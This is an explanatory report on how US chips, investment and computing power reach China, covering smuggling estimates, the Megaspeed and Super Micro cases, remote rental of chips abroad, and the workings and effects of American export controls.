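ProPublica found no evidence that Su had done anything improper. Su's firm said he was a citizen and resident of Singapore and had received no private information about SpaceX. Tomales Bay's lawyer said its investors got only fund accounts and valuations, and that most or all of those on the list were not citizens of an adversary country. But according to minutes of a 2021 sales pitch, the head of Tomales Bay offered a potential Chinese investor business updates, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its finance chief. Whether an investor is passive can therefore depend on private promises that CFIUS never sees. Senators Warren and Kim raised the same concern about ownership in *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX* (2026).

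No passive limited partner in these cases is documented as having passed American AI technology to China. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because CFIUS must keep filings confidential and a company may never discover how a rival learned its plans. Still, the best evidence of technology transfer through investment comes from open takeovers. ITIF's *How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China* describes Continental, an Alabama aircraft engine maker whose logo is an eagle. AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer, agreed to buy it in 2010. Two years after the purchase closed, AVIC produced China's first domestically developed engine of a similar type, and Chinese industry sources credit the acquisition with helping the country develop engines for drones. The branding may have misled customers, but CFIUS knew who the buyer was and approved the sale.

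Critics of tighter screening say it deprives start-ups of money. Nick O'Keefe, a lawyer quoted by S&P Global, said many companies would rather give up a Chinese investment than wait for a decision that might go against them. In 2025, gaps in government funding paused the deadlines for CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in total, long enough to ruin a small company that was running out of cash. But for top AI start-ups as a group, the loss of Chinese money was probably manageable. Even at the time of CSET's study, they had raised about 85% of their funding in rounds with no Chinese investor.

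Requiring disclosure would burden start-ups less than a ban. Swift and Soh want the government to fully enforce the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to report their owners and which the Treasury has largely stopped applying to American companies. But the Act generally covers people who control a company or own at least 25% of it, so companies would not have to report a passive limited partner with 10%. The Known Investor Program would collect such names, but only from funds that volunteer. Requiring funds that back defence suppliers to report their foreign limited partners and any side agreements confidentially to CFIUS would address the gap more directly.

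Such a rule would not stop investors who get the information they want during due diligence and then decline to invest. Start-ups have to guard against that themselves, and ODNI advises them to verify who owns a prospective investor and decide what they are willing to share before negotiations begin.

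## How do restricted American chips reach Chinese users?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it now licenses sales of one powerful model, Nvidia's H200, to approved Chinese buyers. Chinese users also get restricted chips without a licence. Middlemen in third countries buy chips and resell them in China, which breaks American law. American subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy them inside the United States, which is usually legal. Chinese companies also rent remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which the rules generally allowed before November 2026.

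### Resale through third countries

Nvidia often sells its chips to a server maker, which sells the servers to a data-centre operator, and the operator may sell them again. Each seller knows its own customer but not necessarily the final user. American officials can inspect the declared site abroad only with the host government's cooperation.

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege they conspired to divert servers to China and misled inspectors with false documents and dummy servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that the indictment alleges $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company. Prosecutors say the company could not store or use so many servers and that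 most went on to China, but they specify only $510 million worth as having arrived there. No court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw, who is awaiting trial, or Chang, who is a fugitive.

Restricted chips sell fairly openly in China because selling them there is not a crime. For a 2025 paper, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s as of December 2024, but CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several can advertise the same ones.

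C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces smuggling through public records, examined Chinese purchasing contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, and that some of these buyers had military or intelligence ties. The number is very small, but the true figure could be higher because the chips are often buried in large orders for many products. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a longer C4ADS report, also identifies shipment through Southeast Asia as an active route.

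Trade statistics give some indication of that route's size. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since exporters have a reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials, while Chinese importers have little reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a port in a third country.

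### How much has been smuggled?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Press reports often call the 660,000 "chips", but the estimated number of physical chips is about 466,000, because newer, faster chips count as more than one H100.

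Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first started with diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000.

The other calculation starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that buyers arrange to import without a dealer. This gave about 700,000 chips. To get the final figure, Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with different assumptions and blended the results.

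The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling remains undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter has been detected, but allows for a range of 10% to 80% (a note to the study gives 60% as the upper limit). It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

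The cases involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. Epoch AI treats them as separate, but in December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to two of the Super Micro defendants. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, the total counts them twice.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The total is probably in the hundreds of thousands, but the evidence is too weak to show whether smuggling supplied a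 fifth of China's compute or half of it.

### American companies with Chinese owners

Export controls apply when chips leave the United States, so an American company with a Chinese parent can generally buy them inside the country. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* described two such buyers, using ownership records that C4ADS examined at the network's request.

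RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. *US-based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about 10 weeks after its incorporation and later became a "preferred" partner, which gave it priority access to advanced chips. Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a PLA college, though a degree from a military college does not show that someone works for the military. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about what background checks it had done. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

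RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to an unusual customer, Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that earned $609,000 in 2025. Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, also became chairman of Agencia, which then committed to data-centre deals worth about $500 million or more. Agencia did not respond to CBS, but in February it had described the new business as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. Agencia's small size, new line of business and shared chairman are good reasons to ask who will use the servers, but they are not evidence that the servers went to China.

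The investigation also covered Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling chips to China. Topmost's website lists it as an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, which makes servers with Nvidia chips, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026). In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client that it said it had reported to the authorities. It did not publicly identify the client as Topmost. Deutscher's account includes no reply from RiCloud, Topmost or the third company, Aivres.

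Aivres is by far the largest of the three. It makes servers in California and was the American arm of the Chinese server company Inspur. The Commerce Department put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023, and the American company had been renamed by that August, Asia Times reports. Aivres itself is not on the list, and Nvidia ranks it as an "elite" partner, the highest level. The New York Times analysed trade records and found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. This included about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China.

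Those exports could be legal because their destinations were outside China. Deutscher calls Aivres an Inspur subsidiary, while a commentator in Asia Times says it no longer belongs to Inspur's listed company. Aivres's ownership could matter in January 2027, when the suspension of the rule on affiliates of Entity List companies is due to end.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use remote access to send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights, all without importing a chip. Before November 2026, American rules stopped companies from shipping the best chips to China but did not stop operators elsewhere from buying the chips and renting them to Chinese customers. Operators still had to check sanctions lists and obey rules against certain uses, such as weapons work.

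INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a company in Jakarta. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built them into servers that the Jakarta company then bought. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Much larger companies did the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, believes that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Biden and Trump administrations both allowed Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States as well. Carnegie thinks that they probably preferred other countries because American agencies can more easily collect intelligence inside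 the United States. American officials have much the same worry about Chinese data centres.

Washington had known about the gap for years. TechSpot notes that a Biden administration rule would have restricted overseas leasing to Chinese customers, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. BIS could also have attached conditions to its export licences, but Carnegie suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. For Washington, rental does have an advantage over smuggling, because an operator can cut off a customer, while a smuggled chip is hard to recover. But cutting off a customer helps little if it has already downloaded the model it trained.

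*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was mapping these arrangements by August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to them. Chinese firms hurried to reserve foreign capacity in early November because they expected new restrictions (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, The Business Times, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese customers. Owners then put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The sell-off suggests that operators had bought many of those chips with Chinese customers in mind.

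### How much of China's compute is rented?

The best-known figure is that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune opinion piece, attributes it to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, citing an article in The Economist. The piece gives no method or uncertainty range, so the figure deserves less weight than Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which readers can check step by step.

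King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggests that the share could be higher. She calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute would increase China's AI compute by more than 60%. An increase of 60% would make rented chips about 38% of the new total, whereas a share of a quarter would require an increase of only a third. Her figure describes a possibility, not observed rentals. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know either unless it makes them identify those customers.

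Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips, so the two figures can be roughly combined. If Chinese companies rent a quarter of their compute and a third of the rest comes from smuggled chips, renting and smuggling together account for half of the total. The estimates may cover different dates and count compute differently, so the true share could be well above or below half.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

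Megaspeed, founded in 2023, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and became one of Nvidia's most important customers in the region. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The Information later put the Nvidia shipments it facilitated at $7.5 billion or more. Aivres was a major supplier. The New York Times found that Megaspeed and another company, Aolani, used Aivres servers to provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, which the rules then allowed.

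The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing activity that suggested chips were being diverted. The Jerusalem Post's *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, a Reuters report, gives the official timeline. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Huang left Megaspeed on 30 August 2025.

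The public first learned of the suspicions from the press. New York Times reporters visited sites in four countries for *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025, and found a nearly empty office in Singapore. Nvidia replied that there was no evidence of smuggling, that it had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, and that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, though possibly as a precaution. Former American officials argued that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should have ruled out the sales, as Shilov reported for Tom's Hardware.

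Restricted chips may reach Chinese users through intermediaries in other countries. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies get around American export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

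Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board at first ruled out his return but reinstated him unanimously 11 days later, saying that it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should come back. At the time, federal prosecutors were investigating one of the company's customers. There is no public evidence that Trump's support affected the investigation, and prosecutors brought new charges two weeks later.

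In early December Huang testified to Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. In his prepared remarks, he said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He also said the government had never warned him about her in a formal briefing.

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, to the case against Liaw and Chang, and is the first to focus on Megaspeed's role. Prosecutors accuse Shao of paying for servers for Megaspeed, helping to arrange their shipment to China, and using his own companies to hide who the orders were for. All three men face charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods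 and defraud the government. Shao, who is a fugitive, faces up to 30 years in prison, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

Megaspeed, Nvidia, Alice Huang and Jensen Huang are not among the defendants, and the Justice Department says it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Before the new charges, Megaspeed said its business was legitimate and lawful.

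### Did Megaspeed's chips reach China?

Some of Megaspeed's chips probably reached China, but the number is unknown. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at another company's data centre. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all 50,000 were diverted.

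The indictment is better evidence, because prosecutors will have to prove who ordered and shipped the servers. But it is still only an accusation, and it covers fewer chips than the gap in Nvidia's count. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports more than 1,000 servers in Shao's case, which would hold more than 8,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

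Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences connected with suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. The government has barred her from returning, and Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people.

### Did the Chinese military get them?

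The public evidence on military use consists mainly of prosecutors' statements. They say Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military", and one alleged recipient was a conglomerate with such ties. One of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But "ties" can mean very little, as the published grounds for the 1260H list show, and a conglomerate could use the chips for civilian work. Prosecutors have not publicly identified a PLA unit or weapons project that used Megaspeed's chips.

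There is stronger evidence that Chinese military organisations get American chips from other suppliers. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, found that export controls had led to failed tenders and shortages but had not cut off the military's access. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply a PLA unit and organisations placed on the Entity List for military ties. The average contract was only about $250,000. Some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records do not show that every deal included them.

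### Did anyone gather intelligence?

Alice Huang could have helped Chinese intelligence, for example by passing on what she knew about chip purchases, even if she learned none of Nvidia's secrets from Jensen Huang. Two people familiar with the inquiry told Reuters that she was probably an "asset", someone who shared information, rather than a fully trained spy, and that American agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Reuters could not reach her or verify the reports of espionage, and Beijing rejects them. American authorities have said they have no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Jensen Huang.

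On the day of the new charges, the New York Times reported, citing American intelligence officials, that other Megaspeed executives had also stayed in contact with China's main spy agency, according to Gooding's *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*. If the report is true, the suspicions are less likely to rest on one person's private life. But contact does not show what anyone passed on, and Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services when asked.

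Jensen Huang's denial is also limited evidence, because he may not know which of his remarks would have been useful. Even casual talk about production plans or meetings with officials can interest an intelligence service. No published evidence identifies a secret that Alice Huang obtained from him, and by 9 December 2026 prosecutors had not announced espionage charges against anyone in the case.

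## How do American chip controls work, and have they slowed China?

American chip controls limit which chips companies may send to China and, since November 2026, how much computing power foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies. They have probably slowed Chinese AI by keeping advanced chips scarce, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best public American ones. The US government has also repeatedly changed its rules on what China may buy.

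### The parts of a control

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS lists controlled items by code. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and servers that contain them are 4A090. China belongs to Country Group D:5, a group of countries under American arms embargoes, and faces the strictest licensing treatment.

An export may need a licence because of its end user, even if its destination does not require one. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the parent company is headquartered in China. The end use can also make a licence necessary. A part that most Chinese customers could buy without a licence may need one if the exporter knows that it will go into a supercomputer or a missile.

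The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so rules that covered only American-made goods would miss most AI chips. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so a Chinese company can't get around the controls by designing its own chip and having TSMC make it. In October 2023 BIS put the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, then needed an American licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

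### How the rules measure a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Most of the computation in AI models consists of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out.

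Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion steps a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because each number has twice as many bits.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | Restricted since October 2022 |
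| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Made for China, restricted since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Made for China, has needed a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | BIS presumes it will refuse a licence |

Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't account for a chip's memory or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Both affect how well the chip trains and runs AI models, and Nvidia has designed chips for China to take advantage of such details in the export rules.

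### From the first limits to the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rules covered a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 barely met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip connections on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 could still calculate as fast as the H100.

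In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. BIS also began to restrict slower chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area, which stopped manufacturers from splitting a fast chip into several small ones. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below another threshold of 2,400. It was poor for training but had fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export it to China.

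The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It favoured 18 close partners, nearly shut out China and other embargoed countries, and gave the rest quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the standard quota at 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 of the best chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced an export control on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models.

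The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the entry for model weights. The United States therefore has no export control specific to model weights, though broader rules on end users and end uses may still apply.

Dropping enforcement without removing the rule caused confusion about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed licences. They had needed them since November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they still did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. By then, Quartz (2026) reported, there was concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence.

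### The opening to H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rules.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips and now considers each application on its merits. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X falls just inside the first limit. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

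- Sales to China must not delay American orders, and may not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS continued to presume refusal for exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, so it became easier, at least on paper, to send H200s to the company's servers in China than to those in Malaysia.

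The government collects its share through a 25% tariff on chips made in Taiwan, which enter the United States for testing before going on to China, as Introl's *The H200 Paradox* describes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a federal law forbids BIS from charging for licences. An import tariff avoids the wording of both prohibitions, but a court might still treat it as an export tax because the chips are imported only to be re-exported.

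### What BIS approved

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's licence records for Nvidia and AMD. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the two companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide as much processing power as about 880,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

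But most of the approved chips had not reached Chinese buyers. As of February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

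Beijing's own limits on H200 imports probably explain much of the shortfall. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November. That number is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales unless Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold.

The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). All four are on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether there had been any serious security review. But the list does not prohibit exports, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some of the buyers were added to it only after BIS approved their licences.

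Two little-known companies in the records, New Matrix and Maginfra, may have ties to firms on the Entity List. BIS approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers when the company was less than 17 months old. New York Times reporters who visited its registered address in Beijing found an unfinished, empty office, and the property managers had no record of the company. Chinese corporate records connect two of its main owners to companies linked to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. The reporters had earlier found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, which analysts link to the server maker Inspur, which is also on the Entity List.

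Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called both companies fake and said he suspected they were fronts for smuggling. Neither company replied to CNBC's requests for comment. An empty office gives BIS good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where any chips went. These chips were allowed to go to China, so diversion would mean passing them to a Chinese user that BIS had not approved. Nobody has published evidence of that.

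All the applications from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the rating is almost useless for deciding which ones to check. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. BIS says several agencies take part in each decision and that it reviews every application for security risks. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four did not suggest BIS was approving everything. The rest may include chips in requests that were still pending, so this figure does not give a refusal rate.

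### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is the first American rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments and may still change. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. BIS considers each application individually. The requirement also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips.

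Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that equals about 758 H100s, or roughly 95 standard servers. It equals only about 333 of Nvidia's B200s. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, would have used about seven times the limit.

A cluster just under the limit is still useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model that made it famous, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which score the same as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months. The limit would therefore not have stopped a company willing to wait that long from training V3, but it is a serious obstacle to training the much larger models of late 2026.

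An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings that it runs as one system, because the rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centers", which share work and copy data over a network. A Chinese developer could presumably still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but training one model across them would be slow and difficult.

The controls exempt commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed, so a data centre may use any number of chips to serve ByteDance's feeds. But the same chips can train a language model, and the operator therefore has to know what its customer is doing with them.

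BIS also now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those countries. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to show a foundry that their chips are not restricted AI chips.

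Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", though that threat may not deter an operator that needs no new chips. BIS has also made claims about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge.

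The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote BIS's rule, according to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said he had never seen this before. The arrangement suggests that the White House did not trust BIS to close the gap, though officials have not given that as the reason.

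### How the Remote Access Security Act differs

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the bill has not become law. It would let BIS require a licence for remote use of a controlled chip, much as it can for exports. The November rule regulates the chips themselves and requires a licence when a data centre changes customers.

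That difference matters most inside the United States. A cloud company in Virginia that rents chips to a customer in Shanghai exports no hardware, so the November rule does not stop the rental. The bill would let BIS regulate such rentals and give it a firmer legal basis for acting against foreign operators that bought their chips before November. But the bill sets no limit like the 12 million TPP cap, and a future administration could decide not to use the power it gives BIS.

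### Have the controls slowed China?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without controls, and each available measure misses something.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, because the smuggled chips would be about a third of the total. Yet within about six months, Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million more. This strongly suggests that the controls had held back purchases. Applications can exceed real demand, though, because two sellers may apply to supply the same customer, and a company that expects to be refused has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

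The United States has much more compute than China. In early 2025, it had about 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more on data centres. Counting chips in China also understates what Chinese developers can use, because it leaves out the compute they rent abroad.

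Chinese factories have not made up the difference. A July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites the American government's estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce no more than 200,000 of them in 2025. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, so output may have grown quickly. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made more than two million components for some of Huawei's chips after intermediaries hid who the customer was. Huawei's sales figures can therefore overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

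*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. The article gives little detail about how these shares were measured. Market share also doesn't measure output, since Chinese companies would gain share simply because Nvidia could not sell its best chips, even if buyers ended up with less compute. If the figures leave out smuggled servers, Nvidia's real share is higher.

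Prices are stronger evidence that the controls have restricted supply. In autumn 2026 a server with eight B300 chips cost nearly $3 million in China, about seven times the average price at which RiCloud agreed to lease out servers with the same chips. A lease and a purchase are not directly comparable, but the difference is so large that Chinese buyers must be paying heavily for scarcity and legal risk. Smugglers supply chips at that price, but not enough to make them plentiful.

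Chinese developers also say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their V3.2 model knew less about the world than the best closed models because they had trained it with less computation. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Developers might exaggerate shortages to get help from the state or excuse a weak product. But DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is more believable because the company was admitting a specific flaw in its own model.

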